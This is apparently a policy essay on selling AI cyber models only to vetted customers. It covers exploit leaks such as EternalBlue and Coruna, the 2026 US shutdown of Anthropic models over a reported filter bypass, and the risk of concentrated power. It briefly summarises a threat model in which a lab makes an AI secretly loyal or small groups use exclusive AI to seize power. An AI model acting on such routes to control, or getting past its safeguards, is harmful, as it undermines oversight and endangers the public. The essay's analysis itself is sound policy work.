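The VEP applies to zero-days that the government or its contractors discover, and that definition doesn't depend on the tool used. If an NSA analyst finds a flaw with Mythos, the agency should submit it just as it would a flaw found by hand.

The NSA has apparently been involved in testing Mythos for defence. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that tests of the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Supporters of government access hope for this kind of use. But classified systems also run commercial products. If the model finds an unknown flaw in one of those products, the government can patch or isolate its own copy without telling the maker, which leaves everyone else's copies exposed.

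It is less clear what happens when a lab finds the flaw and tells the government. If the lab shares it under a confidentiality agreement, an agency might argue that the exemption for non-disclosure agreements applies. That exemption exists because sellers want to protect their business, so it would make little sense for a lab that wants the flaw fixed. The lab could avoid the problem by reporting the flaw to the software's maker at the same time.

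Companies can also share information about flaws found with AI through a new government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the White House created it under an executive order and the Treasury helps to run it. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), wrote in July that Gold Eagle's effects on other federal disclosure programmes were still uncertain. The clearinghouse could get warnings to defenders faster. It could also give intelligence agencies an early look at unpatched flaws, so it needs a clear rule about whether the agencies may use what they see.

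A lab could make disclosure a condition of sale without waiting for the government to write better rules. For example, it could require an agency to report any flaw it finds using the model within 60 days of finding it. OpenAI already forbids government customers to use its cyber models for offensive operations, but that ban doesn't specify what an agency may later do with a flaw it found while defending a network. A disclosure requirement would be difficult to enforce, because a lab can check what a customer found only if it can see the customer's work, and an intelligence agency will usually want to keep that work secret.

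### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The labs had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

The two companies published a joint statement on 5 December but didn't announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

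There is a good defensive reason for the NSA's request. An encryption method can take years to replace because it is built into everything from bank cards to satellites, so publishing a serious weakness too early could do enormous damage. But the NSA also reads other people's encrypted messages as part of its job, and a weakness known only to it and two American companies would be extremely valuable for that work. Either motive could explain the request, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

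The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. A pause at two companies lowers the chance that they find another weakness, but it doesn't stop researchers elsewhere from finding it. It could even leave the public worse off if the people who would have disclosed the weakness stop searching while a hostile government continues.

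The VEP gives the public little protection here. It governs what the government does with flaws, so it can't require a lab to publish or stop it from publishing. Labs can still warn the people who maintain encryption standards, but they would lose some of that freedom if all further work had to go through a team that coordinates with the NSA.

### China's rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report a flaw to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also restrict publishing details before a patch is available and forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

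In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud followed the security industry's usual standards by reporting Log4Shell, one of the most serious flaws of the decade, to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

Early reports can help a government warn its hospitals and banks, but they also give it a steady supply of unpatched flaws. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded in a 2023 paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that some of these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations.

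The American system is better for the public, at least as designed. The VEP is meant to get information about flaws from the government to the companies that can fix them, while the Chinese rule makes companies report flaws to the government. Ball notes that China, Russia and Iran aren't known to have anything like the VEP. The Chinese rule also gives the United States a reason to disclose more, because a flaw that American agencies keep secret may already be in a Chinese government database.

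Selling these models only to governments would bring the United States closer to China's arrangement. Officials would learn about many of the most dangerous flaws first, and the companies that could fix them would have to rely on officials to report them. Project Glasswing avoids much of this problem because Apple, Google and Microsoft can use such a model to search their own code without waiting for the NSA.

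## What became of hacking tools held or bought only by governments

Long before AI models could write exploits, intelligence agencies built their own or bought them from specialist companies. Several of these tools later reached criminals and rival spies, and some governments used theirs against journalists. Selling dangerous capabilities only to governments relies on them to keep the tools secure and use them properly, and these cases are the closest available evidence of whether they would.

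### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. An attacker could use it to run code on another machine without a password or any action by the user. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. A former NSA employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal".

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who was in the group or how it got the tools. After learning of the theft, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

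On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts and estimated that it led to over 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

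NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began with a hijacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread through company networks. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to get their files back. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, and the US and Britain blamed the Russian military.

That $10 billion overstates the cost of the NSA's secrecy. NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit, but it also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, including machines with Microsoft's patch. Both attacks came after Microsoft released that patch, WannaCry by 59 days and NotPetya by 105, so they mainly show how slowly people install patches. Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it began using it, people would have had years to install the patch before the leak.

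An agency can also lose control of a tool by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using NSA tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suspected that the group had seen an NSA attack and copied what it found.

### Pegasus and Hacking Team

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which takes over a phone, reads its messages and can turn on its microphone. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to vetted government agencies for fighting crime and terrorism. Israel's defence ministry has to license each export.

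Outside investigators repeatedly found other targets. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers had used Pegasus against about 1,400 of its users, and Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of them as journalists, activists and other members of civil society.

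Two years later Amnesty International and a group of news organisations investigated a leaked list of some 50,000 phone numbers. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus on 37. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets. The 37 phones are good evidence of abuse, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the 50,000 had Pegasus, because the investigators didn't choose the 67 phones at random.

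WhatsApp sued NSO, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California found the company liable for the hacking. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in damages the following May. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

The lawsuit also revealed how much control NSO had. According to WhatsApp's court filings, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. NSO also acknowledged that it had cut off ten government customers for abuse, which shows that a supplier can withdraw a hosted hacking tool. But cutting off a customer doesn't undo the spying, and outsiders discovered much of the known abuse by examining victims' phones.

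Hacking Team, an Italian competitor, lost control of its product in July 2015, when an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its emails, contracts and source code. The files showed that the company had sold to Sudan, which it had denied, and to other governments with poor human rights records. They also contained an exploit for an unpatched flaw in Adobe Flash, which most browsers then used to play video. Criminals added the exploit to their tools within days, at about the time Adobe released a patch.

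The company said after the leak that it could no longer control who used its technology. Five years later, the Russian security company Kaspersky found that attackers had adapted some of the leaked code to spy on diplomats and charities.

### The executive at Trenchant

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight of the company's tools and sold them to a Russian broker, which Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) identifies as Operation Zero. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

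The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams signed contracts in which the broker promised an initial payment for the tools and further payments for technical support. Prosecutors put the total at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million.

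Williams admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. That figure doesn't include any harm to people whose phones or computers the buyers broke into, and the government has published no estimate of that harm. A prosecutor said the tools would have let Russia reach "millions of digital devices", which describes possible access rather than actual break-ins.

Background checks would probably not have stopped Williams. Lawfare reports that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined one of the companies that became Trenchant. TechCrunch, citing court documents, reports that Trenchant learned in October 2024 that one of its tools had leaked and put Williams in charge of the investigation.

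### iPhone exploit kits reach criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) describes the best-documented case so far of a government-grade tool passing to criminals. The tool was a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, arranged into five chains. When someone opened a malicious web page, the kit checked their iPhone model and software version and launched the matching attack.

Google tracked Coruna's use by three sets of users in 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using it on carefully chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites to attack only selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance websites to attack any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location. Their version searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and targeted 18 cryptocurrency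 apps.

Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. It is also unclear who built the kit. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) argues that the United States very likely built it, and that someone leaked or stole it. iVerify sells phone security, and its brief gives little evidence for these claims. Kaspersky (2026) concluded from the code that Coruna is an updated version of a framework used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it uncovered in 2023. This is good evidence that professional spies once used the code, but not that they were American. The Justice Department hasn't said which exploits Williams sold, so its account doesn't connect him to Coruna.

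A second kit, DarkSword, spread even faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reported on 18 March that several surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had been using it since at least November 2025. About a week after researchers identified it, someone leaked a version online, according to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026). Governments also continued to use it. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian government report that hackers had attacked targets in Ukraine by planting DarkSword on news and government websites there.

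By autumn, criminals were spreading both kits through online advertising. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked one operation to more than 480 advertising domains and found that it targeted people in over 47 countries between May and November. The operation's records matched each stolen cryptocurrency wallet to the sales channel that had brought in the victim. On 16 November, a different attacker hijacked scripts that at least 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC, loaded on their websites. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) notes that investigators hadn't reported any iPhones taken over in that attack.

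iVerify has the best available figures on how many people these kits have affected. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that the company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers, and 0.7 per 1,000 at businesses. Criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of the detections. The rate for all iPhone owners could be lower, since people who check their phone for spyware may already have a reason to worry.

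Most of the known victims had not updated their phones. Google captured part of Coruna in February 2025, more than a year after Apple had fixed the browser flaw it used. On 30 November 2026, WhatsApp said it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update. It didn't name the malware behind the decision, but according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026), Coruna and DarkSword are the likely cause.

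### The exploits that never leaked

Defenders of government stockpiles can point out that these are a few cases from several decades. Agencies have presumably held many more exploits than have become public, and most of those never caused an attack like WannaCry.

That is probably true, but nobody outside the agencies can calculate a leak rate, because both the stockpiles and the most successful thefts are secret. The CIA learned of one theft in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the agency's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had taken the documents about a year earlier. The agency's review concluded that if he had secretly given them to another country instead, it might still not have known about the theft.

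Governments also say that important operations depend on secret exploits. Outsiders can partly check one such case, the FBI's 2015 takeover of Playpen, a website for sharing images of child abuse. Visitors used software that hid their location, and the FBI used an exploit to reveal it. The bureau credits the operation with at least 350 arrests in the United States and with identifying or rescuing 55 American children. The arrests and convictions are in court records, but outsiders can't check whether the FBI needed that particular exploit, because it refused to disclose the code. In 2017 prosecutors dropped the charges against one defendant to keep the code secret.

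Claims about intelligence work are harder to check. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, used four zero-days and reportedly destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges. Neither government has officially acknowledged it. It also spread to tens of thousands of computers unconnected to Iran's nuclear programme, though it did them little damage.

### What export rules and sanctions changed

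In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to cover software for breaking into computers. When the United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security researchers objected that it would require licences for ordinary work such as reporting a flaw to a foreign company. The group added exemptions for that work in 2017, and the US rule took effect in 2022. Labs would face the same problem if a rule covered every model that can find a flaw.

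Licensing had some effect on individual companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company needed separate permission for each sale outside Europe. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts the American technology a company can buy. Israel then cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37.

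In 2023 President Biden barred US agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have used to violate human rights. The US measures hurt NSO's finances but did not shrink the spyware industry. The Atlantic Council counted 31 American investors in spyware companies by 2024, 20 of them new that year. In 2025 the US immigration agency revived a contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel.

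Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for the trade in hacking tools. More than 20 governments backed its code of practice in April 2025, but Israel did not. The code asks governments to control exports, supervise their own agencies and help victims, but it is voluntary.

The sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026 targeted the resale market directly. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes them as the first use of a US law against the theft of trade secrets. The sanctions make it harder for the broker to do business with Americans, but they can't retrieve the eight tools. Operation Zero also has less to fear from US sanctions than NSO did, because it is a Russian company, pays in cryptocurrency and has the Russian government as a customer.

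Coruna passed from a surveillance customer to spies and then to criminals in 2025, when most of these rules were already in force. The rules put pressure on companies that want Western customers and investors, but they have had much less effect on people who trade exploits in secret.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

An exploit is a small file that anyone with a copy can use, so the NSA couldn't cut off whoever had EternalBlue. A customer who uses Claude Mythos 5.2 on Anthropic's servers never receives the model, so Anthropic can still cut the customer off.

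The target of an attack also can't capture the model. The Chinese group that Symantec described could apparently copy an NSA tool because the NSA had sent it to a computer the group was watching. If an agency used an AI-written exploit instead, its target might recover the exploit but would learn little about how to build the next one.

But the lab can't recall an exploit that a customer has already saved. If an agency uses a hosted model to build a library of iPhone exploits and then loses access to the model, it still has the library, and an insider like Peter Williams could still sell it. Exploits made by the model carry all the old risks, and those risks grow if agencies keep more exploits because they are cheap.

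A stolen model would be worse than a stolen exploit, because patches wouldn't make the model useless. Coruna works only on iPhone software released before 2024. Roshan and Stein found that the criminals behind MoldyRoost had been trying to cover newer versions with two more kits, one of them described in a code comment as "fills post-Coruna gap". Someone with the model's files could ask it for a new exploit after each patch. The supply wouldn't be endless, since defenders with better models will remove many of the flaws that the older, stolen model can find.

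A thief would also need expensive computers to run the model, whereas EternalBlue ran on an ordinary laptop. The size of the model's files is less of an obstacle. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, only two and a half times the amount of data the intruder took from Hacking Team.

NSO is the closest parallel to a lab that hosts its model, because it also ran much of the system and could disconnect customers. Its record suggests that being able to cut customers off does little good unless the supplier looks for abuse and is willing to lose their business. If an agency insists that the lab keep no records, the lab may not learn of abuse until a victim complains.

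A classified installation removes most of the advantages of hosting. If the agency runs the model on its own isolated network, the lab can't switch the model off or see what it does, so the agency could misuse it without the lab finding out. There would also be a second copy of the files to guard. Isolation makes theft over the internet much harder, but it does less to stop insiders such as Schulte and Williams.

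| Arrangement | What the lab can do about misuse | What past cases suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's servers, with records | Spot it, investigate it and close the account | Abuse continues unless someone checks, as with NSO |
| Lab's servers, without records | Close the account, usually after an outside complaint | Outsiders may have to find the abuse, as they did with Pegasus |
| Agency's isolated network | Very little, beyond enforcing the contract | A trusted insider can steal the tool, as at the CIA and Trenchant |
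| Exploits saved by the customer, wherever the model runs | Report the flaw, if the lab knows about it | Copies can spread for years, as with EternalBlue and Coruna |

The agency could keep its own records on an isolated network and let an independent inspector with the right clearance read them. That would restore some of the oversight the lab had lost. The inspector would need the power to stop the agency from using the model, and would need to report to someone other than the officials who run the agency's hacking operations.

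## Whether restricted sale puts too much power in a few hands

An independent inspector could check how an agency uses a model, but someone still has to decide who gets it. Under restricted sale, the lab chooses the customers, and the government may have to approve them. Those customers then have a tool their rivals lack, and the lab's home country can deny access to everyone abroad.

| Who holds the power | What exclusive access would let them do | An example from 2026 |
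|---|---|---|
| The lab | Turn customers away, set terms for governments, keep its best model for its own staff | Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans |
| The government | Favour friendly companies, punish critics, spy on opponents | US officials reportedly approved OpenAI's customers one by one |
| Organisations on the list | Secure their products before rivals can, help write the rules | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a jailbreak standard with Anthropic |
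| The lab's home country | Cut off foreign banks, hospitals and armies | The United States barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models |

The lab and the government can restrain each other. Since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed new applications for the company's top tier of cyber access, so presumably neither can add a customer alone. But either can reject an applicant, so an honest defender has to satisfy both to get access.

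The organisations on the list deserve more attention. Amazon is a member of Project Glasswing and, according to the Associated Press, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. It also employs the researchers whose report of a bypass led the government to act against Fable 5 in June. Amazon is now helping to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic hopes will become the basis for industry-wide rules. Nothing suggests that Amazon reported the bypass to gain an advantage. Anthropic has invited other companies to join the drafting, but the companies already on its list started it.

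### The voluntary order of 2 June

On 21 May, President Trump refused to sign an early version of an order on frontier models. According to PBS, he disliked the text, cancelled an event with technology executives and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

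Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners.

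The Associated Press described the 30 days as coming before public release, but under the actual wording, the government can see a model before any bank or power company on a private list does.

The order explicitly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls it "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up substantial government procedures, including a review window before release. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If they do, the list of customers could be broader than one a lab would draw up alone.

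But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, no way for a rejected applicant to appeal, and no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It also lets the NSA, which sometimes benefits when flaws stay unfixed, decide which models the government should see first.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power instead. It sent Anthropic a directive barring every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier.

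Export controls usually stop goods or software from leaving a country, but US rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

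A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, but the government hasn't published it. Much of the public account comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's filters.

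*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, the directive was less of a surprise than Anthropic's statement suggests.

The government reasonably feared that hostile users could get past Fable's filters and use its hacking abilities. There was a case for acting before investigating, because officials couldn't be sure on a Friday afternoon that the bypass was minor. A detailed public explanation might have taught attackers how to use the bypass.

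Banning foreigners was still a poor response to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, and a foreign spy can lie about being American. If the filters had failed, the government should have wanted them repaired or the model taken offline for everyone, and the ban didn't directly require either. The case for urgency was also weak once Anthropic, Amazon and outside experts had looked at the evidence, because less capable models could do the same things.

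Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, since no lab can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic does want the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

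Alex Stamos, the security expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the shutdown had any factual basis. He said Chinese models carried the same risks, so the shutdown made no sense for a government that wanted to beat China.

Others suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Ball noted that the administration was willing to export advanced chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, saying it had described its product "as a munition in every press release".

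Girnus has a point about the marketing, but it doesn't settle whether the directive was justified. A lab that warns honestly about a dangerous model would also attract the government's attention. If warnings lead to sudden shutdowns, labs will have a reason to warn less.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a chosen group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". The filtered version, Fable 5, stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls on both models.

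The more dangerous version therefore came back first. That fits the idea behind restricted sale, that a lab can trust vetted customers more than filters. But Lutnick gave a much vaguer explanation when the controls ended. He wrote that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which could mean fixing one jailbreak or almost anything else.

The government's influence continued after the controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, American and foreign. According to Quartz (2026), only a narrow set of American organisations had the model on 9 July.

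Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their filters, advance copies of its reports on hackers, staff to work on shared priorities, and computing power for government research. Some of this built on nearly two years of cooperation, and much of it sounds useful. But Anthropic announced these promises on the day the government lifted the controls, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can't tell which ones it would have made anyway.

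### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers. OpenAI writes in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the preview at the government's request and shared the participants' names with officials, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved each customer's access. Being able to reject customers would give the government much more power than just seeing their names. OpenAI didn't name the customers at the time, so outsiders couldn't check whether the selection favoured anyone.

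OpenAI rated Sol below its Critical threshold for cyber risk. The model found flaws in two browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, which is a fair reason for caution.

CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. General release began on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick had been involved, and called the process a "collaborative back and forth". OpenAI had accepted the delay as a short-term step, but it objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

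It is hard for a lab to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product. The June order promised a voluntary system, but officials were reportedly deciding who could buy a commercial product before they had finished designing that system.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." The Commerce Department used a legal power against Anthropic, so "no law" fits the OpenAI list better, but her complaint about process applies to both. The delays were short and both companies got their models back on sale, but the administration never had to show that it had applied the same rules to the two companies or to their customers.

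### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The June directive followed months of conflict between the government and Anthropic over a separate issue, the Pentagon's use of Claude. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

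Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she pointed out that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. That is good evidence against the official reason, since a military that feared sabotage by Anthropic would presumably not keep trying to work with it.

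On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this means acting with bad intent, as a foreign spy would.

The two judges in the majority disagreed. They read "manipulate" as operating or controlling something skilfully, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that they thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deception and doesn't cover a contractor that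 openly enforces its own terms.

Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins 2026) lists as ongoing in November. In practice Anthropic can't get Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude except in their Pentagon work. MeriTalk described the position this way after earlier rulings in the spring, and the later rulings split the same way.

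The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army can't safely depend on software its supplier may switch off during a war, and it is free to buy from someone else. But the designation also restricts what contractors may use, so it affects more than the Pentagon's own purchases.

The appeals court's reasoning could weaken restricted sale. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn ordinary contract terms into grounds for exclusion. The association has an interest in limiting the government's power over its members, but Henderson raised much the same concern. OpenAI bans government customers from using its cyber models for offensive operations, and every lab with a restricted model relies on its power to cut customers off. If the Pentagon considers such a limit unreasonable,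 a lab's willingness to enforce it could count as evidence that the lab is a risk.

### Whether exclusive access could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, is the best-known statement of the worry about concentrated power. In the past, people planning a coup needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse or warn somebody.

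The report describes several ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could secretly make an AI loyal to themselves and then sell it to the army. The risk that bears directly on restricted sale is that a few people in a lab or government could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could take over.

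A plot is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot with 200 people stays secret with probability 0.98^200, or about 2%. With 20 people, the probability is 67%. If a model could do the work of the other 180, the plot would go from almost certain exposure to a good chance of secrecy. Real people influence one another, so the exact odds would differ, and a secret plot can still fail.

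The argument is weaker when hacking is the only exclusive capability. A group with the best cyber model could read its opponents' messages, shut down a television station or disrupt an emergency response, but it would still need armed people to obey it afterwards. That could change if armies come to rely on autonomous weapons, because someone who hacked enough of them could control or disable part of the army. It isn't clear that the 2026 models could do this, since Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target.

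Exclusive access to these models also hasn't lasted long. Rival labs caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks, and open-weight developers nearly did within five months. Forethought's researchers are more worried about a lab getting far ahead of everyone else because its AI does much of its research. A few months of exclusive access might still be enough for a group that was already waiting for an election or a political crisis.

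How worrying this is depends largely on who gets access. Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to organisations that run and repair the systems plotters would want to attack, and many of those organisations don't answer to any government. Selling only to governments is much closer to what Forethought fears. One president or prime minister could control every copy outside the lab, and the companies that might have fixed the flaws wouldn't have the model.

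Government customers have already used Pegasus to spy on journalists and activists. If a model makes phone exploits cheap, a government that now watches a hundred critics could watch thousands. Such surveillance seems a better reason to oppose a government monopoly on cyber models than the risk of a coup.

### Why selling to everyone doesn't solve this

Selling the unfiltered model to everyone would end exclusive access, but it would also arm gangs, militias and hostile governments. A group outside the state could use it to disrupt an election that a president might otherwise have tried to manipulate. The 2% example also applies to terrorists, who need to recruit people who will keep quiet.

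General release with filters avoids some of this concentration of power, but the lab and its approved customers still have the unfiltered version, so at least for hacking, it spreads power less than it first appears to.

Forethought recommends a middle option of sharing powerful systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. Restricted sale can do that if the list includes organisations that could resist an abusive government or lab. Glasswing looked for organisations whose failure could harm huge numbers of people. That criterion works well for finding power companies and software makers, but it can miss the courts, election offices, opposition parties and newspapers that a government seeking more power would most want to hack.

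Not every organization outside government would need direct access to the model. An independent security company could use it to test a newspaper's systems, as long as the government couldn't stop the company from taking the newspaper as a client.

### What labs have before anyone else sees it

Limits on who can buy a model don't apply to the lab's own staff, who get it first. They can use it before outsiders know what it can do, and often without the filters that customers get.

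The June order does little about this. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still in development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release, so they never start for a model that a lab uses internally and doesn't plan to release. Anthropic's promise to let officials test important models also refers to testing before broad release.

The 12 June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees but, as Anthropic described it, didn't bar its American employees. For two weeks, those Americans may have been among the very few people who could still legally use Mythos 5. That was an odd result for a measure meant to reduce danger, though the government presumably worried less about Anthropic's engineers than about foreign hackers.

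Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new frontier models may protect the public from misuse by customers, but if the company keeps using those models itself, the gap between what its staff and the public can use will widen. Outsiders can't test a model that only the lab can use, and they may not even know that it exists.

Internal use can harm people who never agreed to it, as the break-ins during the labs' own tests showed. It could also give a lab an unfair business advantage, because its staff could search competitors' software for flaws. There is no good public evidence that any lab has done that, but a rule that covers only customers wouldn't stop it, and nobody outside the lab would be able to notice.

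### Allies and poorer countries

The directive, as Anthropic described it, did not distinguish between foreign adversaries and ordinary users in allied countries. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. The Stimson Center warns that countries dependent on American frontier AI now know that the United States can withdraw it at will, and that some may turn to Chinese models.

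A sudden cut-off would do more damage to a country that had built the model into its defences. A bank in Poland that scans its code with Mythos every night could fall back on older tools, but a security team that had replaced half its staff with AI agents would have a much bigger problem. The harm in June was limited because Anthropic's older models stayed available and the newest ones had been on sale for only three days.

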